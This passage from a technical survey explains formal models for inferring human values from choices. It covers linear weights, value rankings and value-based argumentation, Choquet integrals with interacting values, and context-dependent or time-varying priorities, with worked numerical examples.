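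This rule makes sense if a norm either promotes a value or does not. A norm that promoted only the top value would then score 4, while a norm that promoted both of the others would score 3. If norms can promote values to different degrees, though, a large difference on a lower value can outweigh a small difference on the top one.

As with the driver's two roads, the ranking of the values doesn't determine which option wins. The duty to clean up everything wins if civility counts more than five times as much as timeliness, but the milder duty wins if civility counts twice as much.

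Related work tries to stay closer to the ranking. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) objected to choosing norms with numbers when decision-makers have only qualitative information. They ranked whole sets of norms using the preferences between values. In *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, Serramià Amorós, López Sánchez and colleagues (2021) generalised the problem to choosing any set of objects based on ranked features.

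### Value-based argumentation

In value-based argumentation, a ranking of values settles conflicts between arguments instead of comparing options directly. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* assigns each argument one value that it promotes or defends and records which arguments attack which. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacker's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed.

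Bench-Capon developed the model for disputes between people, but it also works for one person's deliberation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, give the example of Sarah, who can't go on holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore that argument and keep her old car.

In an example from the ethics literature, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and is close to a coma. While Carla, another diabetic, is out, he enters her house and considers using some of her insulin.

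| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin to save his life | Life | – |
| B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | Property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates her, he doesn't infringe them | Property | B |
| D: He need not pay, since nobody should die for being poor | Life | C |

To find what Hal should accept, start with the arguments that nobody attacks, remove the ones they defeat, and repeat.

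- If he ranks life above property, D defeats C. That leaves B standing, but B can't defeat A, because life ranks higher. Hal may take the insulin and owes Carla nothing.
- If he ranks property above life, D fails to defeat C. C then defeats B, since both rest on property, and nothing is left to defeat A. Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

An observer therefore cannot infer which value Hal ranks higher from his taking the insulin, but can infer it from whether he thinks he should pay, provided that these are the only arguments he considers. A ranking of values here also differs from strict priority, because someone who ranks property first can still take the insulin if another argument defeats the objection.

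The model ignores how much of a value is at stake. If life ranks above property, an argument about a tiny risk to life defeats an argument about losing everything one owns. The ranking also can't settle a conflict between arguments that rest on the same value. If Carla might need the insulin herself, the attack on A succeeds under either ranking unless something rebuts it. Bench-Capon handles this by adding a fact, such as that Carla has plenty of insulin, and ranking facts above all values.

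Each argument is also assigned only one value. An operation that served both achievement and benevolence would need a separate argument for each, and the two could not combine to defeat an argument based on a higher-ranked value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the model to a government that wants to reduce road deaths. Speed cameras would save lives but intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom. Driver education would also save lives but would strain the budget. Assuming that both measures work, the decision depends on the ranking:

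| Ranking, highest first | Decision |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Cameras |
| Freedom, life, budget | Education |
| Budget, freedom, life | Neither |
| Freedom, budget, life | Neither |

The paper says that the last ranking leads to education, but by its own definition the argument about cost would defeat the argument for education, because budget ranks above life. A government that did neither would show that it ranked life below both budget and freedom, but not which of those two it ranked higher.

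Court decisions are good evidence for this kind of inference because courts explain their reasoning. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), a New York court decided who owned a fox that one man was hunting when another caught and killed it. The argument that pursuit alone doesn't create ownership promoted clear law, and the argument that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough promoted useful activity. The two arguments conflicted, and the court accepted the first, so it can't have ranked useful activity above clear law. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe systems that derive preferences between values from such precedents and apply them to new cases.

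The search through possible rankings can be large, because ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If the observer knows a person's ranking, it is usually easy to work out which arguments that person would accept, but it can be very hard to find out whether any ranking would lead someone to accept a given argument.

### The case for simple models

Despite these failures, weights or a ranking are a good place to start, partly because people can read them. A driver who sees that a navigation program's model of her values gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 can object that this is wrong. Morgan and Wyner similarly argue that the decisions of formally specified systems are easier to trace and explain than those of systems that learn their behaviour from data.

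Simple models also need less data. A linear model of ten values has nine ratios to estimate. Allowing for values that overlap or reinforce each other, with one number for each pair, would add 45 more. With only a few dozen choices, the larger model might fit noise in the data and predict new choices less accurately.

Simple models often predict well even when they are wrong. In the cancer simulation, the experts' preferences followed a strict order with small thresholds, but a single reward still predicted 89.1% of new comparisons correctly, against 92.4% for the ranked model, which had the advantage of matching the experts' ranking structure. Roadworld's inaccurate weights did similarly well. In many choices, one option is probably far enough ahead that most reasonable rules would select it.

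A model that predicts well can still lead to bad decisions. When Hüyük and colleagues used each model to devise treatment plans, the simulated experts preferred the ranked model's plans to the single-reward model's in 69% of comparisons, although this figure varied widely between runs. The difference was larger than the gap in predictive accuracy would suggest, probably because a program searching for the best plan will favour plans that its model scores too highly, even if such plans were rare in the data.

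*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts people into groups with similar preferences and learns a value system for each group, but still assumes that each value system is a set of linear weights. The method could group together everyone who prefers the guided tour and still find no weights that explain their choice, if the scores stayed the same.

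## Interaction between values

A surgeon might prefer authority to excitement at an obscure clinic but the reverse at a famous hospital. No set of weights fits her preferences, because how much authority adds for her depends on how much esteem she already has, so a model of her has to let values interact. The best-studied models of this kind give a number to every set of values as well as to every single value. They come from multicriteria decision analysis, which helps people compare options by several criteria at once, and values can serve as the criteria.

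### A number for every set

A capacity gives each set of values a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding a value to a set never lowers its number. In *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, Labreuche and Grabisch (2008) interpret the number as the worth of an option that is perfectly satisfactory on every value in the set and completely unacceptable on all the others.

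Suppose that a woman cares about tradition (T), security (S) and novelty (N), and has this capacity:

| Set | T | S | N | T and S | T and N | S and N | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A perfectly traditional option with no other merit is worth 0.4 to her, and so is a perfectly secure one. An option with both merits is worth only 0.5, because the two values are redundant. She wants tradition and security for much the same reason, to have something stable in her life. Tradition and novelty are complementary. Novelty alone is worth 0.3, but tradition and novelty together are worth 0.9, more than their sum of 0.7, because she likes old things best when she can do something new with them. A linear model is the special case in which the worth of any set of values is the sum of what each is worth alone.

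*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (Angilella, Catalfo et al., 2018) gives an example of each kind from environmental policy. If two pollutants make each other's effects worse, a town with low emissions of both deserves a bonus. But low emissions of a pollutant and funding for research into reducing its harm are partly redundant, because the research should bring emissions down. This redundancy arises because one is a means to the other, as with Miriam's vaccination and her health.

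Whether two features interact depends on what having both is worth to the agent, not on how often they occur together. Redundancy is therefore different from correlation among the available options, though the two are easy to confuse. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, suggest that the number of processor cores in a computer and their speed may be redundant because computers with many cores are usually fast. This isn't a good enough reason, because even if every computer with many cores were fast, a buyer could still get the full benefit of both.

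### The Choquet integral

Most options serve values to some degree, neither perfectly nor not at all. The Choquet integral extends a capacity to these options. Put an option's scores in order from lowest to highest, *x*₍₁₎ to *x*₍ₙ₎, and let *x*₍₀₎ be 0. Let *Nᵢ* be the set of values whose scores are in position *i* or higher. If *μ* is the capacity, the option's total is

*C*(*x*) = Σ [*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *x*₍ᵢ₋₁₎] × *μ*(*Nᵢ*)

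The lowest score counts in full, because every value reaches it. The increase from the lowest score to the second lowest counts in proportion to the number assigned to the set of all values except the lowest-scoring one. Each later increase, up to the highest score, counts in proportion to the number for the set of values that reach it.

The woman is choosing between two jobs. Option A is a post in the family firm in her home town, which scores 0.9 on tradition, 0.9 on security and 0.1 on novelty. Option B is to restart her grandmother's weaving business with new designs, which scores 0.6 on tradition, 0.2 on security and 0.6 on novelty.

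- Option A reaches 0.1 on everything and a further 0.8 on tradition and security: 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50
- Option B reaches 0.2 on everything and a further 0.4 on tradition and novelty: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56

She chooses the weaving business.

The same formula covers the cases that weights could not handle. The man who booked the guided tour could have a capacity of 0.3 for security, 0.3 for novelty and 1 for both. The resort and the backpacking trip then score 0.3 each, and the tour scores 0.45. The surgeon's rule is also a Choquet integral once its total is divided by three, with a capacity of 2/3 for power alone, 2/3 for achievement alone and 2/3 for the two together.

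Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, also describes a veto. If every set of values that lacks security gets a weight of 0, an option's total can never exceed its security score, however well it scores on other values. This resembles how people talk about a value they refuse to compromise on, although a large enough gain elsewhere can still make up for a small loss of security under this veto.

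### Overall importance and interaction

With seven numbers instead of three, it is no longer obvious how much each value matters. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings among its members, measures this as the amount each value adds when the values are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Tradition comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.4. It adds 0.1 when only security is already there and 0.6 when only novelty is. It comes last in the other two orders and adds 0.1. The average is

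(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.283

Security also gets 0.283, and novelty gets 0.433. For *n* values, the general formula is a sum over every set *A* that leaves out value *i*:

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*μ*(*A* with *i*) − *μ*(*A*)]

Shapley values always add up to 1, but using them as weights gives 0.553 for the family firm and 0.487 for the weaving business, which wrongly predicts that she will choose the firm. The weighted sum counts what is largely one merit of the firm twice, and it omits the value of combining tradition with novelty in the business. Someone could therefore know exactly how much each value matters to her overall and still be wrong about what she will do.

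The missing information is in the interaction index. For two values *i* and *j*, it averages how much more they add together than separately, over every set *A* that contains neither:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ [|*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!] × [*μ*(*A* with both) − *μ*(*A* with *i*) − *μ*(*A* with *j*) + *μ*(*A*)]

It runs from −1 for complete redundancy to 1 for complete complementarity. With three values, only two sets leave out both members of a pair, and they count equally:

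| Pair | Third value absent | Third value present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition and security | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Tradition and novelty | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Security and novelty | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

The index is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way. Tradition and novelty complement each other only while she lacks security. Once she is fully secure, their contributions are additive.

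### Choices that reveal an interaction

Her choice of the weaving business is not by itself evidence that her values interact, because a linear model with weights of 0.2 for tradition, 0.2 for security and 0.6 for novelty also favours it, by 0.52 to 0.42. An observer who used a linear model would conclude that she mainly values novelty, and he could not tell from this one choice that he was wrong.

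He can detect the interaction only from a reversal like the surgeon's, which no set of weights can fit. She chooses a purely traditional option over a purely novel one (0.4 against 0.3), but if both options also come with complete security, she chooses the novel one (0.9 against 0.5).

Such clean pairs of choices are rare outside a laboratory, and people may struggle to answer questions about them. Labreuche and Grabisch point out that an option that is unacceptable in every respect but one may seem unacceptable overall, so it is hard to say how much better it is than another such option.

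### Taking interactions from the value circle

A modeller who can't observe how values interact might take the interactions from a theory instead. Karanik, Billhardt, Fernández and Ossowski did this in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making*. Their decision model, mentioned earlier as an exception, doesn't treat values as separate items. It assesses an action by how relevant each value is to the agent, how much the action promotes it, and how the values interact. The version they built combines Schwartz's theory with a capacity and the Choquet integral.

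As an illustration, Karanik and colleagues calculated how well different decisions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma align with an agent's value system. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

This illustrates how the model works but doesn't test whether people combine values in this way. The model also derives a decision from a known value system, whereas an observer has to infer the value system from decisions. The game would provide poor evidence for this because, if the scores of cooperating and defecting depend only on what happened in the previous round, there are only four situations in which to compare them, however long the game lasts.

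A harder problem with deriving interactions from the circle of values is that Schwartz's theory doesn't determine whether a given interaction is positive or negative. Neighbouring values share a motivation, which suggests that they are redundant, since someone who has satisfied one may have little left to gain from the other. But neighbours are also compatible in the theory, which a modeller could just as easily take to mean that they reinforce each other. Opposed values might spoil each other or complement each other, as security and novelty do for the man on the guided tour.

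The sign can decide the outcome. If only pairs of values interact, the Choquet integral becomes

*C*(*x*) = Σ *φ*(*i*)*xᵢ* − ½ Σ *I*(*i*, *j*) |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|

where the second sum counts each pair once. It is a weighted sum with a correction for imbalance. Complementary values lower the total when their scores are far apart, and redundant values raise it. The next table keeps the woman's overall importances fixed and changes only the interactions.

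| Interactions | Family firm | Weaving business |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.487 |
| T and S −0.4, other pairs +0.1 | 0.473 | 0.547 |
| T and S +0.4, other pairs −0.1 | 0.633 | 0.427 |

The second and third rows could describe two women whose values have the same positions on Schwartz's circle and the same overall importance. They would still choose different jobs, because one is satisfied by either tradition or security, while the other wants both or neither.

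An interaction based on average opposition could have the right sign for most people and still be wrong for a particular choice. When an act serves novelty at the expense of tradition, its low score on tradition already records the conflict. A negative interaction between the two values would instead penalise acts that do well on both, like that of the woman at the village festival, who gives up neither value for the other. The model needs a negative interaction only if she gets less from the two together than they would give her separately, and the circle doesn't show whether she does.

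### How many numbers the model needs

The usual objection to capacities is their complexity. A linear model of *n* values has only *n* − 1 free weights. *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) points out that a capacity has 2ⁿ − 2 free numbers, one for every set of values except the empty set and the full set.

| Number of values | Weights | Interactions between pairs only | Full capacity |
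|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 (Schwartz's original list) | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |
| 19 (Schwartz's later list) | 18 | 189 | 524,286 |

Allowing only pairs to interact adds one number for each pair to the free weights.

Learning a full capacity by asking people directly is infeasible. Labreuche and Grabisch estimate that it would take roughly 4ⁿ questions for n values, or about a million for ten.

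Most researchers therefore allow only pairs of values to interact. Angilella and colleagues say this restriction makes little difference in most real applications. It would have made no difference in the surgeon's case, because her rule involves only one pair. In the woman's case, a model limited to pairs gets the choice right, but it can't express that tradition and novelty stop complementing each other once she is secure.

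A model that allows only pairs of values to interact does worse when three or more values overlap. Schwartz's theory gives reason to expect such overlap, since it groups security, conformity and tradition under conservation. Suppose that someone cares only about these three values, and that any one of them would satisfy him as completely as all three together. Each should then have a capacity of 1. If the model treats the three alike, it can give each a capacity of at most 2/3, because a higher capacity would make all three together worth less than two of them. The model would therefore wrongly predict that he gains from satisfying a second value.

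Another way to use fewer numbers is to arrange the values in a hierarchy, with one small capacity inside each group and another for the groups themselves. If hedonism goes with openness to change, Schwartz's four groups contain three, two, three and two values. This requires 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 numbers within the groups and 14 between them, for a total of 30. The hierarchy can represent the man with three interchangeable values exactly. It can't let stimulation interact with tradition in one way and with security in another, because values in different groups interact only through their groups.

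### A common scale for all values

The Choquet integral puts an option's scores in order, so unlike a linear model, it has to compare a score on one value with a score on another. For example, its result depends on whether the weaving business scores higher on tradition or on novelty.

Suppose an observer measures novelty on a scale twice as long, so that the family firm scores 0.05 and the weaving business 0.3. Using the same capacity:

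- Family firm: 0.05 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.475
- Weaving business: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.41

The prediction is now wrong. In a linear model, the observer could correct it by doubling the weight on novelty, as with the units of fuel in the driver's case. Here, no change to the capacity would restore her preferences over all possible options, because the model now treats a tradition score of 0.6 as equal to an original novelty score of 1.2.

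People seldom compare levels on different criteria directly. Labreuche and Grabisch point out that it makes little sense to ask a car buyer whether using 5 litres of fuel per 100 km is better than a top speed of 200 km/h. They propose fixing only two points that mean the same thing for every criterion, "completely unacceptable" and "perfectly satisfactory", and then asking how large the differences between levels are on one criterion at a time. They prove that the Choquet integral is the only formula that fits this kind of information and a few further conditions. One condition is that averaging two people's capacities should average their totals. They defend this condition as reasonable and derive only part of it from the rest.

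Fixing the two points is easier for cars than for values. A car buyer can name a fuel consumption that would satisfy him perfectly, but it is much less clear what perfect security would be, or whether someone who had it would be exactly as satisfied as someone whose life was perfectly traditional.

Timonin criticises a study of hotel reviews for ignoring this problem. The study used TripAdvisor star ratings to work out which features, and which combinations of features, matter to groups such as American businessmen. This required assuming that four stars for location mean as much satisfaction as four stars for cleanliness, and that every step from one star to the next is equally large. But a reviewer who gives four stars for location may only mean that it is good compared with other locations. If so, an apparent interaction between features could come from the way people use the stars.

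A model can avoid the need for a common scale by not using the Choquet integral. Liu and colleagues add a bonus or penalty for each interacting pair to an ordinary sum of values, and learn the whole model from past decisions. They report that their method compared favourably with one based on the Choquet integral on nine public datasets. The tests measured how well the methods sort options into ordered classes, which is not direct evidence about whether they recover anyone's values.

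### Learning a capacity from choices

If the observer does know the scores on a common scale, learning a capacity is fairly simple, at least in principle. The Choquet integral is linear in the capacity, so each choice gives a linear inequality. The woman's choice of the weaving business implies that

0.2 + 0.4*μ*(TN) ≥ 0.1 + 0.8*μ*(TS)

This directly restricts only two of her six numbers. With ten values, each option's total depends on the full set of values and at most nine smaller sets, so one choice between two options can directly restrict at most 18 of the 1,022 numbers. The order of each option's scores determines which ones.

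That creates a difficulty for values with a shared motivation. Suppose that tradition and security always receive the same score as each other. Then the only sets that ever enter the formula are novelty alone, tradition with security, and all three. The observer could learn that tradition and security are worth 0.5 together without ever learning what either is worth alone. These two capacities would predict identical choices:

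| | T, S (each) | N | T and S | T and N, S and N (each) | Index for T and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Complementary | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

With a linear model, the observer would know that he only had to work out how to divide a combined weight between the two values. If the values interact, he can't tell whether they are substitutes or complements. To find out, he would need options that serve one value but not the other, and these are likely to be scarce when the values overlap.

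Formal results about identifiability are more encouraging, but they assume much better evidence. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) gives a definition that requires only that any two different settings of a model give different answers to some possible question. *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) shows that hierarchies of Choquet integrals meet a condition of this kind, since two of them that agree on every possible option must have the same parameters. The two capacities in the table also meet it because they assign different values to a purely traditional option, but the agent may never encounter such an option.

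Timonin adds that a dataset has to be large to determine a capacity precisely, and that size is not always enough. An observer who has to learn the scales along with the capacity can recover both only if the values interact enough. If they don't interact, he can double a value's weight and halve its scores without changing any prediction. Interaction helps because it shows which amounts of two values match. For example, if someone stops caring about extra security once it equals the novelty on offer, the observer can find that point from her choices. Calculating the scales and the capacity together is much harder, though, and Timonin found only a few attempts, all with approximate methods and small examples.

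When the data don't determine a capacity, a learning program still has to produce one. Many programs use regularisation, which penalises complicated models to stop them fitting noise. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) describes an algorithm that looks for a small number of interactions in people's preferences without limiting them to pairs. Favouring few interactions is sensible for prediction, but it affects what the result means. If the tradition and security scores never differ, a program that penalises interactions would tend to report an interaction index near zero because of the penalty, even though the woman might find the two values almost interchangeable.

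Timonin makes the same distinction between prediction and interpretation. Several capacities that fit equally well may all predict new choices, but claims about which values matter most or which are redundant are meaningless if they depend on which of those capacities the program happened to pick. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which trains Choquet integrals as part of an image classifier and merges redundant concepts automatically, suggests that such models can now work at a much larger scale. An image classifier can succeed with any capacity that sorts the images correctly, but that isn't enough for studying a person's values, which requires finding the right capacity.

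Angilella and colleagues keep every capacity consistent with what people have told them, rather than picking one. They call a preference necessary if it holds under all of these capacities and possible if it holds under at least one. They also draw capacities at random from this set and report how often each option comes out ahead. For the woman whose tradition and security scores never differ, this method would leave open whether the interaction is positive or negative. It would still give firm predictions about any new option on which the two scores are equal, but would leave some choices undecided if the scores differed.

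## Priorities that change with context and over time

Capacities, sets of weights and fixed rankings all stay the same from one choice to the next. Someone who seems to contradict herself under a model that uses them may still be consistent. She may mean something more specific by a value than the observer does, or give it different weight in different situations. She may also care less about a value today because she satisfied it yesterday.

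### Values that branch into properties

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that branches from an abstract value into more specific ones and ends in properties that a computer can check. Its example is fairness on uHelp, an app through which people ask others they know for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. Fairness branches into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity means balanced give and take, which the app can check by comparing a member's requests with either all her offers to help or only the offers that someone accepts. Fair treatment includes dividing the work equally among the volunteers, which the app can also check.

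Each value and property has an importance between −1, for something the agent opposes, and 1. A value's importance must be an average of the importances directly below it. Properties that don't matter in a given setting get zero and are left out of the diagram. In the community that supports older people, give and take gets zero and equal division of work gets 0.9, so fairness also gets 0.9. If the zero were included in the average, fairness would get 0.45, and the community would look half as committed to fairness only because it had settled on one meaning of the word.

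To calculate how well some behaviour is aligned with a value, they multiply how fully it satisfies each property by that property's importance, add the results and divide by the number of properties. Suppose a community's rules spread tasks almost equally (0.9), but its incentives to volunteer are mediocre, so give and take is only half satisfied (0.5). If give and take has importance 1 and equal division has importance 0.5, the alignment with fairness is

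(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This score looks worse than it is, because perfect behaviour would score only 0.75. Dividing by the number of properties also means that adding a property can lower the score even when nothing has got worse. If the community adopts a third property with importance 0.1 and satisfies it perfectly, its score falls to (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.1)/3 = 0.35. Dividing by the total importance instead would give 0.63 before the change and 0.66 after it. The published formula for give and take also contradicts the rule it is meant to express, since it counts the property as satisfied when a member's requests exceed her offers.

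Two values that seem to conflict by name may not conflict once it is clear what each name refers to. Suppose an older member needs ten favours and can offer none. Volunteers who help her put benevolence ahead of fairness if fairness means balanced give and take. But if it means sharing the work equally, they can take turns helping her and still be fair. An observer who knew only the words might then conclude that the volunteers rank benevolence above fairness, even though they never had to choose between the two.

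A single word can also hide a conflict. A member who has received ten favours could restore the balance by doing ten tasks, but an equal division of work might allow her only four. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that brings jobs to a region and pollutes it. Two people can both appeal to the good of the community, one to defend the factory and the other to oppose it. An observer who knew how much each of them cared about the community still could not tell which side they were on.

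Taxonomies can also represent overlap, because a specific value can fall under more than one general value. Equal treatment, for example, falls under both social justice and equality. The alignment score adds up properties, so if equal treatment has one property, that property counts once even though it serves two values. This avoids the double counting that occurs when overlapping values are weighted separately. Osman and d'Inverno also suggest multiplying each property by the number of paths that lead to it, which would bring the double counting back.

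### Weights that depend on the situation

Suppose the driver from the first section can drive in a way that gains 0.5 on efficiency and loses 0.4 on sustainability. She drives that way on the highway but not in town. Her highway choice implies that efficiency counts at least 0.8 times as much as sustainability, and her town choice implies at most 0.8 times. Fixed weights can fit both choices only if the ratio is exactly 0.8, which would make her indifferent in both places.

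If her weights depend on the context, there is no contradiction. With weights of 0.7 for efficiency and 0.3 for sustainability on the highway, driving faster gains 0.35 and loses 0.12. With the weights reversed in town, it gains 0.15 and loses 0.28.

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a way to learn such weights from examples. They keep the linear model but let each weight vary with the context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. The learner would receive many comparisons between two routes, each labelled with the context and with how strongly the person prefers one route. It would learn a shared grounding from experts, as in their earlier work, and a new part of the program would estimate how each person's weights depend on the context. The program would give priority to matching the experts,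 which should stop it from distorting what a value means to explain someone's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the design but plan to do so with real data on route choice.

Even if such a program worked well, the driver's two choices would not determine how much her priorities changed. They show only that the ratio of her weights is above 0.8 on the highway and below 0.8 in town. The ratio could have moved from 0.81 to 0.79, or from 10 to 0.1. The observer could narrow this down with more trades, but would need enough of them in each context.

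Her priorities may not have changed at all. Exhaust fumes in town reach more people, so she may think that the same fuel does more harm there. If the loss on sustainability is 1.0 in town and 0.4 on the highway, equal weights explain both choices, because the faster way of driving scores 0.05 higher on the highway and 0.25 lower in town. The model multiplies weights by scores, so an observer can infer only the products from her choices. The proposed program assumes one grounding for all contexts, so it would attribute the whole difference to her weights. An observer could try to tell the two explanations apart by asking her whether a litre of fuel does more harm in town. If she says no, a change in her weights becomes more plausible.

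The driver may also be following a norm. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) models people who combine the action that fits their values with the action that fits their norms. Norms usually follow from values, but people can copy a norm without sharing the value behind it, as when someone works overtime against their own values because colleagues do. If the driver is only copying her neighbours, we would expect her to drive faster on a street where other people do, even though the fumes are just as harmful there.

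### Values that run down

Context can't explain why someone makes different choices in what seems to be the same situation. Some models explain this by letting each value's state fall over time until an action raises it again.

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, describe a robot that chooses meals for an older person. Each of the person's values has a state *S* and a target *T*, and its current importance is

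salience × *f*(*T* − *S*)

Salience is how relevant the value is to the task. The function *f* squares the shortfall, or gives zero if the value has reached its target. The robot chooses the plan with the smallest total across all the values. Because of the squaring, reducing a shortfall from 50 to 40 lowers the total by 900, while reducing one from 20 to 10 lowers it by only 300. Neglected values therefore count for more, and even a highly salient value adds nothing to the total once it reaches its target.

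In the main example, every value has a target of 100 and the same salience. The person's states are 110 for desire (getting the food he wants), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The last column shows the formula's result for each meal.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
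| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, but their published formula ranks the frozen meal first and the local pizza third. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's main attraction adds nothing. Either the program used a different formula or some of the published numbers are wrong.

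Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, compare each of Schwartz's ten values to a water tank. A full tank holds 100 units and loses 5 at every step. Each value also has an importance *τ*, which serves as the threshold for its tank. If the tank's level is *λ*, the value's priority is

100 × (*τ* − *λ*)/*τ*

The agent acts on the value with the highest priority. (One of the paper's formulas selects the lowest, but the text makes clear that the highest is intended.) Everyone needs to satisfy every value from time to time, and people differ in how often. In the paper's example, a charity worker mostly serves universalism and a chief executive mostly serves power, but each sometimes serves the other value.

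The agent therefore acts more often for values that are more important to it. An action raises the level by (100 − *τ*) times a number for how much the action matters. If that number is 1, an action for a value with importance 70 adds 30 units, which last six steps, while an action for a value with importance 30 adds 70 units, which last fourteen. To keep both levels steady, the agent has to serve the first value seven times for every three times it serves the second. But buying a house has a larger effect than buying an ice cream, so an observer who went by frequency alone would underestimate any value that someone serves rarely but in large amounts.

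The order of an agent's actions can also be informative. In the fishing village that Heidari and colleagues simulate, an adult might become a boat captain for power or for universalism, and the job fills only the tank of the value she chose it for. If she took the job for power, she would still be short of universalism, so she would have more reason to donate to the village council soon afterward than if she had taken it for universalism. An observer could therefore use her next action to work out why she took the job. The assumption that an action fills only one tank is doubtful, though, since a surgeon's operation could well satisfy both achievement and benevolence.

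Both models also limit how important opposed values can be together. Cranefield and colleagues don't allow two conflicting values to be important at the same time. Heidari and colleagues require the importances of opposite values to add up to roughly 100, so if universalism has 70, power must have between 20 and 40. An observer using either model would have trouble recognising someone like Nadia, who cares a lot about both freedom and security.

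### An agent who alternates

Suppose Ines spends every Saturday either visiting her parents, which serves tradition, or going somewhere she has never been, which serves novelty. Each value's level drops by 10 points a week, and the level of the one she serves rises by 20. She always serves the value with the lower level.

| Week | Tradition | Novelty | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | Visits her parents |
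| 2 | 60 | 50 | Goes somewhere new |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | Visits her parents |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | Goes somewhere new |

After twenty weeks, Ines has chosen each option ten times. The options are the same every Saturday, so a model with fixed weights has to give the same probabilities each time. The best fit is 50%, which makes her look indifferent, as if she chose by flipping a coin. A coin would produce her exact sequence about once in a million attempts. A model that tracks the levels predicts every Saturday correctly. Even if it allowed for a 5% chance of an exception each week, it would give her sequence a probability of 36%.

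Simpler rules would also predict Ines's choices over these twenty weeks. She might do the opposite of what she did last time, or she might have promised her parents every odd week. A disruption can separate these explanations. Suppose her parents are away in week 3, so she goes somewhere new instead. Tradition falls to 40 and novelty rises to 70.

| Explanation | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
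| She serves the lower value | Parents | Parents | Somewhere new |
| She does the opposite of last week | Parents | Somewhere new | Parents |
| She visits her parents in odd weeks | Somewhere new | Parents | Somewhere new |
| She has fixed weights | Either | Either | Either |

If value states drive her choices, she should make up for the missed visit by going twice in a row.

An agent with constant priorities can still alternate. The household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior* has fixed weights, but how much an action contributes to a value depends on the circumstances and on what the agent has already done, with diminishing returns for repeating similar actions. If a second visit in a row did less for tradition than the first, Ines could alternate while always weighting the two values equally. As with the exhaust fumes in town, her choices depend on the weight multiplied by the gain,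 so we can't tell from them which of the two has changed.

The same paper argues that responding to unmet needs is not enough to resolve conflicts between long-term aims, such as achievement and hedonism. This worry is reasonable for the simplest value-state models. Ines can raise either value in a day, but a student writing a thesis may have to work for months before achievement rises. An agent that always acted to raise its lowest value as soon as possible might never finish a thesis.

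### Explaining too much

The obvious objection to all these models is that with enough contexts or hidden states, an observer can explain almost any choices. If every Saturday counts as a separate context, the observer can choose different positive weights for each one and fit any of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty choices, as long as no chosen option is worse on both values. The observer then has no basis for predicting the next Saturday's choice. This is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.

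Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that if the time of day is part of the context, their program might give someone different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights, for example by grouping similar contexts or using rules that people can read.

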